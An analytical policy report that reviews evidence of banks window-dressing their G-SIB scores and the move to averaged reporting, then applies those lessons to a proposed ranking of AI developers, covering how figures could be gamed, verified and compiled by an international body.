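Ten of the thirteen bank indicators measure amounts outstanding on a single day, which the bank knows in advance. The surcharge rises in steps, so for a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, moving from 229 points to 230 raises required capital by €5 billion. A bank that expects to score 232 therefore has a good reason to let some contracts lapse in December and replace them in January. A bank that expects to score 280 has much less reason to do so, because it could not plausibly shrink enough to fall below 230.

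The Basel Committee working paper *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) used this difference to test whether the scoring method itself causes banks to shrink. It drew on confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. It looked mainly at over-the-counter derivatives, measured by notional amount, the face value used to calculate payments. The 70 banks held about 97% of the world total.

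For each bank and year, the researchers compared the fourth-quarter figure with those for the quarters before and after. A bank with 100 in September, 90 in December and 100 in March has a year-end dip of 10%. Fifteen of the banks had usually been no more than 40 points below a bucket boundary, and the other 55 had usually been above one or far from one. Before the surcharges began in 2016, the average dip was about 5% in both groups. Afterwards it grew among the fifteen banks, passing 20% in 2019, but hardly changed among the other 55.

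This comparison is a difference-in-differences test. Anything that affects all banks every December, such as holidays, affects both groups and cancels out. After allowing for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues found that the scoring method added 8 percentage points to the dip among the banks just below a boundary. Those banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so the extra dip came to about €28 trillion, which the researchers round to €30 trillion. They put this at about 5% of the world total and half of the year-end fall. Their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), gives a range of 3% to 5%.

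The paper's formula for the dip adds the fall from September to December to the rise from December to March, then divides by the average of the September and March figures, so the bank in the example above would get 20% instead of 10%. The formula is probably misprinted, because elsewhere the researchers treat a result of −100% as a sign that a bank's derivatives had more than doubled, which doesn't fit the printed version. If they did use the printed formula, the true effect would be nearer €15 trillion.

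The study has other weaknesses. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant in 2017, 2018 and 2019, but not in 2020 or 2021, when it was about 5 percentage points. The result for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities, was less certain. The researchers also sorted banks by scores that window dressing may already have lowered, so a bank could have landed just below a boundary partly because it shrank. But so many banks would be unlikely to end up there if they had shrunk for unrelated reasons.

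Two studies that Naylor and colleagues review support their conclusion. Bassi and colleagues found that in the last four days of the year, banks close to a boundary cut the repos that counted toward their scores but kept those that didn't. A quiet market in late December can't easily explain this difference, although the study covered only six G-SIBs. Garcia and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2020, year-end dips had lowered the capital requirements of up to 13 banks and kept three off the list. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam) also reports signs of window dressing.

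### Averages instead of a single day

The Basel Committee published the working paper on March 7, 2024, together with a proposal to score banks on averages over the year. The Committee considered averaging quarter-end, month-end or daily values. The table shows how much each option would help with an invented bank that normally holds 100 but cuts this to 80 for five business days, either once a year or at every quarter-end.

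| Figure the bank reports | Shrinks only in December | Shrinks every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 80 | 80 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 95 | 80 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| Average of 250 business days | 99.6 | 98.4 |

The committee preferred daily averages because they would remove the incentive for window dressing. Banks would still report once a year, submitting only the averages. Payments, underwriting and trading volume would stay as they were, since they are already totals for the whole year. The committee was open to averages of less frequent figures for items that are hard to value, such as Level 3 assets, but warned that banks might then move their window dressing to those items.

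Most of the industry disliked the idea. *Consultation response*, by the international finance associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA, argued that the evidence was too thin to justify the change. It noted that trading slows at year-end, that clients reduce their own positions, and that banks regularly cancel offsetting derivatives with each other to reduce risk (compression). It also noted that the study covered only derivatives and repos, while the proposal covered ten indicators. The European Banking Federation objected that the study treated every year-end change as window dressing.

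The EBF's objection is mistaken, since Naylor and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall to the scoring method. Seasonal trading and compression could explain why derivatives dip every December, but they don't easily explain why the dip grew after 2016 only among banks just below a boundary. The associations were right that the result for repos was weak, as the researchers themselves had said, and that nobody had shown the same pattern in every indicator.

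Their table shows that a bank could lower its score by one point by cutting about €5 billion in trading and available-for-sale securities, many of which it could sell quickly. But they concluded that window dressing was unlikely because they calculated that a bank would have to cut its total exposures by €51 billion to get the same reduction.

Their argument about cost is stronger. Banks fill in the template through quarterly processes that include checks on each subsidiary's data. According to GFMA, IIF and ISDA, a large international group would have to rebuild these processes to produce daily or monthly figures, and might fall back on approximations that make the data worse. They recommended averages of quarter-end figures, which many banks could already produce. UK Finance (2024), which represents about 300 firms, also opposed daily averages. In its comment on the BIS website, the World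 Savings and Retail Banking Institute was more favourable and saw benefits in the changes.

Averages of quarter-end figures would cost little to report, but a bank could still lower its average by shrinking its balance sheet at the end of every quarter. Some banks already shrink then because of a separate rule on total borrowing. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that European banks' repos fall by about 12.5% in the few days before each quarter ends.

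The Basel Committee published its final amendments against window dressing in October 2026. It had proposed to start with end-2026 data. The template for end-2025 already collects quarter-end, month-end and daily averages, so supervisors can see how far a bank's year-end figure is from its normal level. The November 2026 list still used the year-end figures.

In the United States, averaging is still a proposal. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve withdrew its 2023 plan and proposed that American G-SIBs report some items as daily averages and others as monthly averages. Daily averages would apply to items that banks can adjust quickly and often track every day anyway, namely derivatives, trading securities, and claims on and debts to other financial institutions. Monthly averages would apply to custody, Level 3 assets, securities outstanding, and foreign claims and liabilities. The proposal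 would also make the jumps between buckets smaller in the second American score, which would reduce the reward for finishing just below a boundary.

In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a 2026 letter, several trade associations asked for monthly instead of daily averages for derivatives. The Fed has given no date for completing the surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expects a December vote on the wider package of bank capital rules.

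### Which AI figures a developer could move

Companies outside banking also window-dress their accounts, but banks can change their balance sheets faster than most, according to an analyst quoted in Retail Banker International's *big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. AI developers can probably change their figures more slowly than banks but faster than most other companies. A developer can't get rid of its own data center for a few days at year-end, but it can end a rental contract or wait until January to switch on a finished building.

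| Figure | How a developer could lower it | How well the proposed template copes |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity (row 7) | Return rented chips or leave new ones switched off around the reporting date | Partly, because a developer could do this at all four quarter-ends |
| Staff with access to unreleased models (row 18) | Suspend accounts for a few days | Partly, for the same reason |
| People who use the models (row 11) | Delay a launch until January | Fairly well, because the figure is a twelve-month average |
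| Training compute (row 1) | Start a large run in January instead of December | Fairly well, because the computation counts in the next year |
| Inference for customers (row 3) | Turn customers away | Very well, because the figure adds up all year |
| Any of these | Move the activity to a company outside the group | Badly, unless the reporting perimeter covers that company |

Rows 7 and 18 should use daily averages. The banks' objection about cost is weaker here because a developer needs software to assign jobs to chips and control who can open a model, and that software can continuously log job assignments and model access. The developer also wouldn't have to value anything, whereas a bank has to value its hard-to-sell assets.

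Yearly totals make window dressing much harder, but a developer can still choose when to do some of the work. The invented developer from the compute section used 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP on training and experiments, including 1 × 10²⁶ for its largest run. Postponing that run from autumn to January would move 14% of this year's training figure into next year's. Delaying a launch has a smaller effect. If a new product would bring in 60 million people, launching it in January instead of November takes 10 million off the twelve-month average.

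Moving activity to an affiliate is more serious because it can hide the activity all year. Suppose a developer owns 40% of a company and pays it to run the developer's internal agents. Averaging the reported figures won't reveal this, and the figures could match every log the developer keeps. The template should therefore require a developer to include work that it directs or that runs on its unreleased models, whoever owns the chips, and to list the outside companies involved. The authority could then ask those companies for the same figures.

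### Checks against other records

The next table compares ways an authority could check the figures AI developers report. The entries on cost and maturity are rough judgments, since no authority yet checks such figures to calculate a score.

| Check | What it can detect | Likely cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement by an officer | Nothing by itself, but it discourages lies and prompts internal checks | A few days of staff time | Routine for company accounts |
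| Outside audit | Wrong classifications, arithmetic mistakes, missing records | Several weeks of specialist work each year | Routine for money, new for compute and agent hours |
| Cloud invoices | Rented chips that the developer left out | Low | Ready to use, once contracts allow it |
| Chip sales | Large amounts of undeclared hardware | Low for the authority, but sellers must cooperate | Usable for rough estimates |
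| Electricity use | More activity than the declared chips could produce | Low where a site has its own meter | Usable for rough estimates |
| Financial accounts | Large gaps between spending, revenue and reported activity | Low for listed companies | Routine, but the link to FLOP is loose |
| Technical verification | False claims about which work ran on which chips | High at first | Some parts exist, but not a complete system |

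A signed statement is worth having because it takes little effort to produce. Since 2002, American law has required the heads of listed companies to certify their accounts. An AI developer's signer should also confirm that the report includes every subsidiary and data center, because an omission is easier to excuse as an oversight than an invented number. But an executive who doesn't know about a mistake will sign anyway, so the figures still have to be checked.

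Auditors can check a sample of the records. If 5% of the jobs in a developer's log have the wrong number of FLOP, an auditor who picks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The auditor should sample large training runs more often than small jobs. The people who do the independent audits in Illinois and the auditors promised under the White House accord could do this work, but they would first need agreed standards for auditing compute.

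An auditor can't find a cluster that was left out of the log by sampling from the log. The auditor has to start with someone else's records and check the developer's report against them. Suppose the invented developer, which has 200,000 chips, reports only 150,000. Its cloud invoices show 90,000 rented chips and its equipment register lists 110,000 that it owns, so the report leaves out 50,000. The dates on the invoices would also show a rental contract that ended in December and began again in January. Invoices are less useful for checking Google, which runs much of its AI on its own cloud, and a cloud company with a stake in the developer isn't a fully independent source.

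Chip makers' sales records are a useful second source, but they include chips that aren't running. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that 20% to 40% of the world's AI chips were not yet in use. Unless someone visited the site, a developer could hide a fifth of its capacity by claiming those chips were still in boxes. Sellers also don't always know who ends up with a chip, because buyers can rent it out or resell it.

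Metering electricity would help with that problem, since chips in boxes don't use any. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100 equivalents is roughly 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 150,000 chips running at full power all year would use about 1.45 billion kilowatt-hours. If the meters showed 1.7 billion, the developer must have had more chips than it reported, or less efficient ones. If they showed 1.2 billion, the authority would learn little, because 150,000 busy chips and 200,000 less busy ones could both use that amount. In a shared data center, this check would require separate meters for each company.

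Financial accounts give a looser check. Suppose the same developer spends $3.5 billion a year on computing. That is about $2 per chip-hour for 200,000 chips running all year, or about $2.70 for 150,000. If other developers pay $2, the higher price should prompt questions, but it wouldn't prove anything, because a company that needs chips at short notice can pay far more than its rivals, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

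Comparing records works best for computation and worst for internal agent hours, which leave no payments or invoices. To check those hours, the authority would have to rely on the developer's logs, an auditor with access to them, and employees willing to report that some of the work had been left out.

### Verification by the chips themselves

Technical verification means checking the computation directly instead of trusting the company's records. Some AI chips can already produce a cryptographically signed statement of the hardware and software in use, a process called remote attestation. Cloud customers can use it to check that nobody has tampered with the machine handling their data. An authority could have each chip also sign a count of its operations, but the chip maker would have to add a reliable counter, and older chips wouldn't have one.

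Another method is to repeat part of a training run. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals. An inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns the training from the start of each one, and checks that the result nearly matches the parameters saved at the end. It won't be identical, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

If a developer divides a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 1,000 intervals and fakes 10% of them, an inspector who repeats 30 random intervals has a 96% chance of finding a fake. Repeating them takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of the original run, which is a lot of computation for one check. The inspector would also need the training data and the parameters, which are among the company's most valuable secrets, so the work would have to happen inside the developer's data center.

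Repeating a run can show that the reported computation happened, which helps catch developers that exaggerate, but it can't reveal a run that the developer didn't report. Finding hidden runs requires a complete list of chips, so the inspector would again have to check invoices, sales and electricity use.

Much of the interest in these methods comes from people designing international agreements to limit AI, such as the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares. Under such an agreement, one secret training run could matter enormously, so inspectors would need to be almost certain there were none. But a score with wide buckets can tolerate an error of 5% or 10%. An authority could start with audits and invoices and add technical checks later, for example where a foreign government doesn't trust the national auditor.

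### One number for two audiences

A developer that wants a low score also wants to impress investors. It may announce huge data centers and record numbers of users, then report much lower figures to the authority. Requiring it to give both audiences the same figures seems like a good solution, because exaggerating would raise its score and understating would disappoint its investors.

AI developers would usually have a reason to report more to investors and less to supervisors, and this conflict would help protect against underreporting. Banks never had this protection, because shrinking at the end of the year can make a bank look safer to investors as well as less important to supervisors, which gave banks a reason to report less to both.

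But the two pressures are rarely equal. Suppose developer A has 900 million users, B has 610 million and C has 490 million. If A claims 1 billion, its score on this indicator rises from 4,500 to 4,762. With a bucket running from 3,000 to 4,999 points, A stays in the same bucket, so exaggerating does not hurt it. B's score falls from 3,050 to 2,905, which moves B down a bucket even though B reported correctly. The score would discourage A from exaggerating only if A were just below the next bucket.

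A developer can also give investors and the authority different figures without lying, by using two definitions. It could tell investors how many people use any product with an AI feature, and tell the authority how many sent a request to a model. The template should therefore ask for the latest figure the company has given investors, with a short calculation that explains the difference. Misleading investors can bring lawsuits and penalties under securities law, so the company has a separate reason to be careful with the public figure.

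This check helps most with revenue, user numbers and announced computing capacity. It does little for yearly inference or internal agent hours, which investors rarely see in a standard form. Publishing those figures after two years would let investors compare them with the company's earlier statements, but by then an exaggerated number could already have helped the company raise money.

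## Which body could compile and publish an international ranking

Ranking AI developers worldwide would require someone to combine the figures that companies have reported to different governments. Several authorities share this work for banks, and the two that produce the scores and the list have no legal power over any bank.

| Task | Who does it for banks | Legal power over a bank |
|---|---|---|
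| Ask for a method | G20 leaders | None |
| Write the template and the formula | Basel Committee | None |
| Collect the figures and validate them | National supervisors | Yes |
| Compute the scores | Basel Committee | None |
| Publish the names | FSB, after consulting the committee and national authorities | None |
| Impose the surcharge | National authorities | Yes |

The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee, 2018), and the Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations (Financial Stability Board, 2012). Both bodies decide by consensus, so a large member can hold up a decision without a formal veto. This probably helps explain why the list of insurers stopped in 2017, when US representatives were reportedly refusing to endorse it. The Basel Committee borrows most of its professional staff from member authorities, and the BIS hosts both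 secretariats in Basel.

### Why countries follow rules that nobody can enforce

Members of the Basel Committee promise to write its standards into their own law by an agreed date and to let other members review the result. Once the standards are law in a country, its bank supervisor can punish a bank that refuses to report.

The reviews can change what countries do. In 2013 the committee graded China's capital rules "compliant", according to CLMR's *Report on China’s implementation of Basel III published by the Basel Committee* (2013). The review had started in January, and in July the Chinese bank regulator issued extra notices that brought its rules closer to the standard, according to beSpacific's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013).

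Countries outside the committee also adopt its standards. Jones and Zeitz list several reasons from earlier research. Ready-made rules are cheaper than designing new ones, and a regulator that copied successful countries is harder to blame after a crisis. Adopting the standards can also help a country's banks enter the markets of committee members. *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* (Knaack, 2017) explains that when a bank from a non-member country wants to open in a member country, the regulator there has to examine how the bank's home country supervises it.

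China had 19 banks in the main sample for end-2025, more than any other country, according to the Basel Committee. Five of them are on the latest list, with surcharges of 1% to 2%, as Yicai's *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (2026) reports. All five are large and state-owned, so the Chinese government is accepting an international formula for banks it controls.

Knaack studied why China adopted stricter capital rules than the committee asked for, and did so earlier. He used internal Chinese policy journals and interviews with 12 regulators in China, Hong Kong, the United States and the European Union. The rules cost Chinese banks little because the banks were already in good financial shape. The banks wanted a better reputation so that they could expand abroad, and the regulators wanted more standing among their foreign colleagues. Strict international rules also helped one group of officials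 curb lending after the huge stimulus program of 2008 and 2009. Xi (2016), in *Why Has Basel III Become Hard Law for China?*, similarly argues that the bank regulator was partly serving its own interests, since it needed strict rules to stand up to powerful opponents at home, including the banks.

Both studies are about capital rules, and Knaack's interviews ended in 2015. But filling in a template costs a bank much less than holding extra capital, so the same motives could easily explain why Chinese banks report their figures.

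These motives would be weaker for AI. A bank needs a foreign regulator's permission to open a branch, but a Chinese developer can reach foreign users by putting its model's weights online, without asking anyone. Reputation might still matter to a developer that wants to sell to European hospitals or banks. Otherwise, governments would have to offer something else that developers want, most obviously chips.

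### Six tests for a candidate

The bank arrangement suggests six things to look for in a body that would do this job for AI:

1. The body or its members must be able to compel developers to report, because one large gap distorts everyone's score.
2. It must keep exact figures secret, since even a total can reveal what the largest developer does.
3. Its staff must know enough about AI to tell when a figure is implausible.
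4. It must not depend on the developers, who all have an interest in where the bucket boundaries fall.
5. The United States and China should both belong, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.
6. It needs authority to name companies if the list is meant to help customers as well as regulators.

The Basel Committee meets the first test only through its members. A small international body can therefore compile and publish a ranking if strong national authorities support it. The ratings below are judgments based on what each body does now or what its supporters propose.

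| Candidate | Compelled data | Secrecy | Technical skill | Independence | US and China | Naming firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB and Basel Committee | From financial firms only | Good record | In finance | Yes | Both | Financial firms only |
| OECD | No AI data | Good record with tax data | In statistics | Yes | US only | Only those that volunteer |
| Network of government AI institutes | No | Some experience | In testing models | Mostly | US only | No mandate |
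| EU AI Office | Yes, within the AI Act | Legal duty | Growing | Yes | Neither | Models, not firms |
| UN scientific panel | No | Not set up for it | Outside experts | Yes | Both in the UN | No mandate |
| China's proposed organization | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | US unlikely | Undecided |
| Agency modeled on the IAEA | If a treaty allows it | Yet to be built | Yet to be built | Yes | If both sign | If a treaty allows it |
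| Industry-funded US regulator | Later, as a condition of US deployment | Yet to be built | Strong if developers lend staff | Doubtful | US only | Undecided |
| Private compilers | No | Mostly not needed | In estimation | Varies | Not applicable | Yes |

### Bodies that already exist

The FSB and the Basel Committee have the right membership and a procedure that works, but their weakness is their mandate. The FSB's charter limits it to financial stability, and any other tasks its members agree on must fit within the charter. Its American members are the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator, and its Chinese members are the finance ministry, the central bank and the bank regulator. None of these agencies is an obvious choice to collect data on training compute or internal agent hours.

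The FSB could still help with row 14 of the proposed template, which counts the customers that depend on a developer's models. Its members supervise banks and insurers, so they could collect the data on financial customers. If the FSB also named the developers itself, investors might expect governments to rescue them, which is the same moral hazard as with banks.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, already runs a reporting system for AI developers. It launched the system in February 2025 for the Hiroshima process, a set of commitments that the G7 countries drew up for companies building advanced AI. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Taking part is voluntary, and the answers are mostly descriptions rather than numbers that the OECD could add up to produce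 a ranking.

The OECD's work on tax is a better precedent. Multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million report their income, taxes and staff in each country on a standard form. They file the form with their home tax authority, which passes it to other countries' tax authorities under confidentiality agreements. The OECD publishes anonymized statistics from these forms. China isn't an OECD member, but in 2016 it signed the multilateral agreement on exchanging the forms. So China can take part in a data exchange that the OECD designed, at least when it gets other countries' data in return.

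Governments' AI testing institutes have their own network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Its members know more about AI models than any financial regulator does, so they would be good at writing definitions for a template.

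The testing institutes have much less power to get figures. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as lacking any mandate to make companies report incidents. The US government also shifted CAISI's work toward standards and innovation in 2025. The institutes depend on developers' goodwill to see models before release, and developers might be less forthcoming with an institute that also helped to rank them.

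The EU AI Office is the only public body in the table that can already demand a comparable compute figure. The AI Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, so there is a legal precedent for publicly naming AI systems. But the office's powers come from rules about models on the European market. It has no obvious right to know how many American hospitals depend on Claude, or how many hours agents work inside OpenAI on models never released in Europe. The American and Chinese governments would also probably treat a European ranking of their companies as further European regulation. The office could supply good data and publish a regional list, but it couldn't convincingly rank developers worldwide.

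The United Nations has the broadest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel summarizes existing research, and no one has to send it company data. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. A UN body could endorse a template or give smaller countries a say in it, but it would be a poor place to keep a developer's confidential figures because so many governments would want to see them.

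In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. It might attract developing countries that have no seat in the OECD or the network of institutes. But it would have much the same problem compiling a ranking as an American body would, because the US government is unlikely to share figures on OpenAI's inference compute with Shanghai, and China is unlikely to share Alibaba's with Washington.

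Private organizations can start compiling a ranking without anyone's permission. Epoch AI already estimates developers' compute, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index collects what companies disclose. Private compilers can name any company and correct a bad definition within a week. They can't compile a list that imposes duties because they can't compel companies to provide data, but they would be valuable critics of an official list. If an authority's compute figure for a developer were half of Epoch AI's estimate, someone should investigate the difference.

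### The American proposal for an industry-funded regulator

In 2026 the American debate turned to a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for advanced AI. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

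Under the plan, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. That condition would give the body real power, since no leading American developer could realistically ignore it.

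Nguyen and colleagues, who work on AI policy at American think tanks, consider the model reasonable but worry about who would pay. They compare it with credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA tries to prevent this kind of conflict of interest by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but critics fear that those representatives can gradually develop conflicts of their own.

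They suggest dividing the work by source of money. Developers could pay for shared testing tools, but no industry money would go to the people who define "safe" or "tested". The same division would suit a ranking. Developers could fund software that counts operations on their chips, while a public budget paid the people who decide which operations to include. A compulsory fee, which New York's office already has, would also be safer than a voluntary contribution, because a developer that disliked its score couldn't threaten to stop paying.

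The White House accord of September 2026 raises the same concern on a smaller scale, because the companies hire their own outside auditors. Companies normally hire the auditors of their financial accounts too, but those auditors work under detailed standards and can lose their licenses.

The second objection concerns national security. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset, whereas tests of advanced AI quickly would. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would also become a major target for spies. If intelligence agencies controlled the body too closely, it could become an arm of them without their usual protections. If they were not involved, it could miss dangerous capabilities that an adversary would find first. The proposed solution is a small group with security clearances and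 three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and secret details. These levels would be agreed before the first classified finding.

A ranking would be much less sensitive than these tests. The body compiling it would know how much computation a developer used, but would never need to examine a model or learn how to make one help with a weapon. This is a good reason to keep the two jobs in separate institutions. If one body did both, it would probably keep the ranking figures as secret as the test results, which would make even a user count harder to share abroad.

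Foreign governments would also be reluctant to accept the results. Nguyen and colleagues expect resistance in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to an industry-funded American body, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments. China would have even less reason to trust it. The proposal could produce a good national authority for collecting and checking American data, but another body would have to compile the international list.

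A body run by developers would also face a legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit isn't about sharing data, and it may fail. But if public statements can lead to a lawsuit, a body in which rivals exchange figures on chips and customers would be an obvious target.

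Until 2023, American antitrust agencies had guidance on when such exchanges were safe. They wrote it for health care, but other industries also used it. A third party had to collect the data, the figures had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to draw on at least five firms, none with more than 25% of the total. By Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would each have exceeded that limit in a five-company sample. The risk is much smaller when a law requires each developer to report separately to a public authority, because the government decides what to collect and the companies don't have to agree on anything.

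### An inspection agency or a committee of regulators

Some researchers would prefer a far stronger body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of testing institutes. It would start with joint tests of models, then agree on safeguards at international summits, monitor whether countries followed them, and eventually try out inspections of data centers.

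Access to chips would give countries a reason to join. Under a second agreement, which Belfield compares to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules. He argues that this is practical because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

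An agency like this would have excellent data for a ranking. If it knew where the chips were and received usage reports from the largest data centers, it could calculate much of the compute section of the template itself. But Belfield accepts that building such institutions could take years or decades. The plan also requires countries to admit inspectors to some of their most valuable buildings, which is a lot to ask for a ranking that only sorts developers into wide buckets. And the threat of losing chips is less effective against a country that can make its own.

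Mehta's lighter design is the closest published proposal to a G-SIB regime for AI. It would create a category of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" for developers whose failure or compromise would have serious effects across the AI sector. Developers would qualify based on their models' capabilities, their concentration of compute and how far other systems depend on them, but Mehta doesn't give a formula for deciding which ones qualify.

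The proposal does have a formula for the possible reach of harm from a single model:

**effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the sector. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has an autonomy of 0.8. If one country's experts put its reach at 0.3, the product of the three numbers is 2.4 × 10²⁵. If another country's experts choose 0.5, it is 4 × 10²⁵, two-thirds higher. To address this problem, Mehta proposes standard tables for choosing autonomy and reach, but an international compiler would still have to make sure that everyone used the tables in the same way. Adding up reported FLOP and users takes less judgment, which makes it easier for countries that don't trust one another.

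Under Mehta's system, each country would name a coordinator, with no central regulator above them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would receive reports and CAISI would assess them. The EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute would have similar roles. These bodies would all use a common reporting form and recognize one another's work. That could be enough for handling incidents, but someone would have to calculate the total for a score based on shares.

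Mehta also considers the risk that a government coordinating the system could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities or punish companies it dislikes. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials may use the data, a short list of what they may collect, court review of decisions to put a developer in the top category, and an expiry date for the system unless lawmakers renew it. An international ranking would need the limits on use and collection even more, because a developer can sue its own government much more easily than a foreign one.

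The most workable option is probably a new committee of national AI authorities, with a small staff inside an existing organization. The G20 could give it a mandate, since the United States and China are both members. The committee would write the reporting template and compute the scores, while each country collected and checked its own developers' figures. The OECD could host the staff because of its experience with tax data, as long as China had a full seat on the committee. The committee's members could publish the list jointly, so that no single government or company would own it.

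This arrangement would have the Basel Committee's main weakness as well as its strengths, because a country that disliked its companies' scores could block the list. The members should therefore approve the formula and the bucket boundaries before anyone calculates a score, and let the committee's chair publish the results without another vote. A country could still leave, but it would have to do so openly.

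National politics would also matter less if the formula decided most cases. The American system for designating important nonbank financial firms relies more on officials' judgment. According to Mehta, US authorities tightened it in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to reverse part of that change.

### How figures would move between authorities

American states already need a way to share AI reports, because California, New York and Illinois each run their own system. Narayan proposes that New York use a platform financial regulators already have, which would let the states share confidential AI safety reports securely without new legislation. The idea suits New York particularly well because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator.

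The other two states would be harder to include because their AI reports go to emergency management agencies, which would need access to a system designed for financial supervisors. To calculate a score, the states would also have to put the same page of figures on all three forms. One state could then collect the page for the others to use, so developers would file it only once.

The platform itself probably wouldn't work across borders. State officials share a legal system, and American courts can punish someone who leaks a company's secrets, but a foreign regulator would be outside that system. California's law lets the state pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. A state or federal law would probably have to allow the transfer of figures, and the receiving country would need to promise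 to protect them equally well.

The committee would need very little data, however. The proposed template has five scored indicators, so ten developers would report fifty numbers a year. The committee wouldn't need the confidential details behind those numbers, as long as it trusted the national checks. It could ask for details only when a figure looked wrong, and the home authority could answer without handing over the developer's records.

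Four of the five indicators would come from the developer's home country. The fifth, the number of customers in critical sectors that depend on the developer, would have to come from the countries where those customers are. If Germany found 400 hospitals and banks that couldn't run for a day without developer A, an American company, and Japan found 100 and the United States 700, the committee would add them up to 1,200. Even a country without a large developer would therefore have figures that the others need, which could help to keep countries cooperating.

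These checks could be peer reviewed, as bank rules are. Every few years, inspectors from two other member countries could visit an authority, review how it audits developers' logs, and publish a grade, without needing to see the logs themselves. The United States and China would probably accept inspectors from third countries more readily than each other's.

### If a major country stays out

Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, dropped out of the bank sample in the exercise based on end-2021 data, after taking part for ten years. In March 2022 the BIS had cut off the Russian central bank from all its services and meetings, according to Reuters' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). *What happens when a bank drops off the systemic risk radar?*, an article on Risk.net, notes that it isn't clear whether the Basel Committee excluded Sberbank or the Russian side withheld the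 data. Russian decrees issued in response to sanctions apparently allowed the bank to withhold its data.

Sberbank's absence had a negligible effect on other banks' scores. Its last score was 30 points, far below the cut-off of 130. Removing a bank with 0.3% of the total would raise a score of 200 to about 201. Three banks left the sample that year and three others joined, including two from China, so the totals didn't suddenly shrink.

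But the replacements provided no information about Sberbank, which had foreign exposures of €77 billion at the end of 2020. Its Austrian subsidiary collapsed in March 2022 as money drained out. The public lost its best source of data on the bank just as the risk became real. Countries are most likely to stop sharing figures during a conflict, when other countries have the most reason to want them.

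Losing China would be much worse. Chinese banks made up 31% of the sample's total exposures in the same exercise, according to *What happens when a bank drops off the systemic risk radar?* If they all left and nobody replaced them, every other bank's size score would rise by 45%. A bank with 300 points for size would get 435, which would add 27 points to its final score and could push it into a higher bucket even if its business hadn't changed.

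An AI sample would be even more fragile, because no spare developers of similar size could fill the gap. Suppose American developers account for 75 units of some activity, Chinese developers for 20 and everyone else for 5. A developer needs 1,000 points to be listed.

| Countries that report | Total | Score of an American developer with 9 units | Score of a European developer with 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
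| All | 100 | 900 | 300 |
| All except China | 80 | 1,125 | 375 |
| All except the United States | 25 | No score | 1,200 |

Without China, the American developer would be listed by mistake, but the remaining companies would still be in the correct order, and the list would be useful under an accurate title such as "developers in participating countries". A list without the United States would hardly be worth publishing, because a European company with 3% of the world total would look systemically important.

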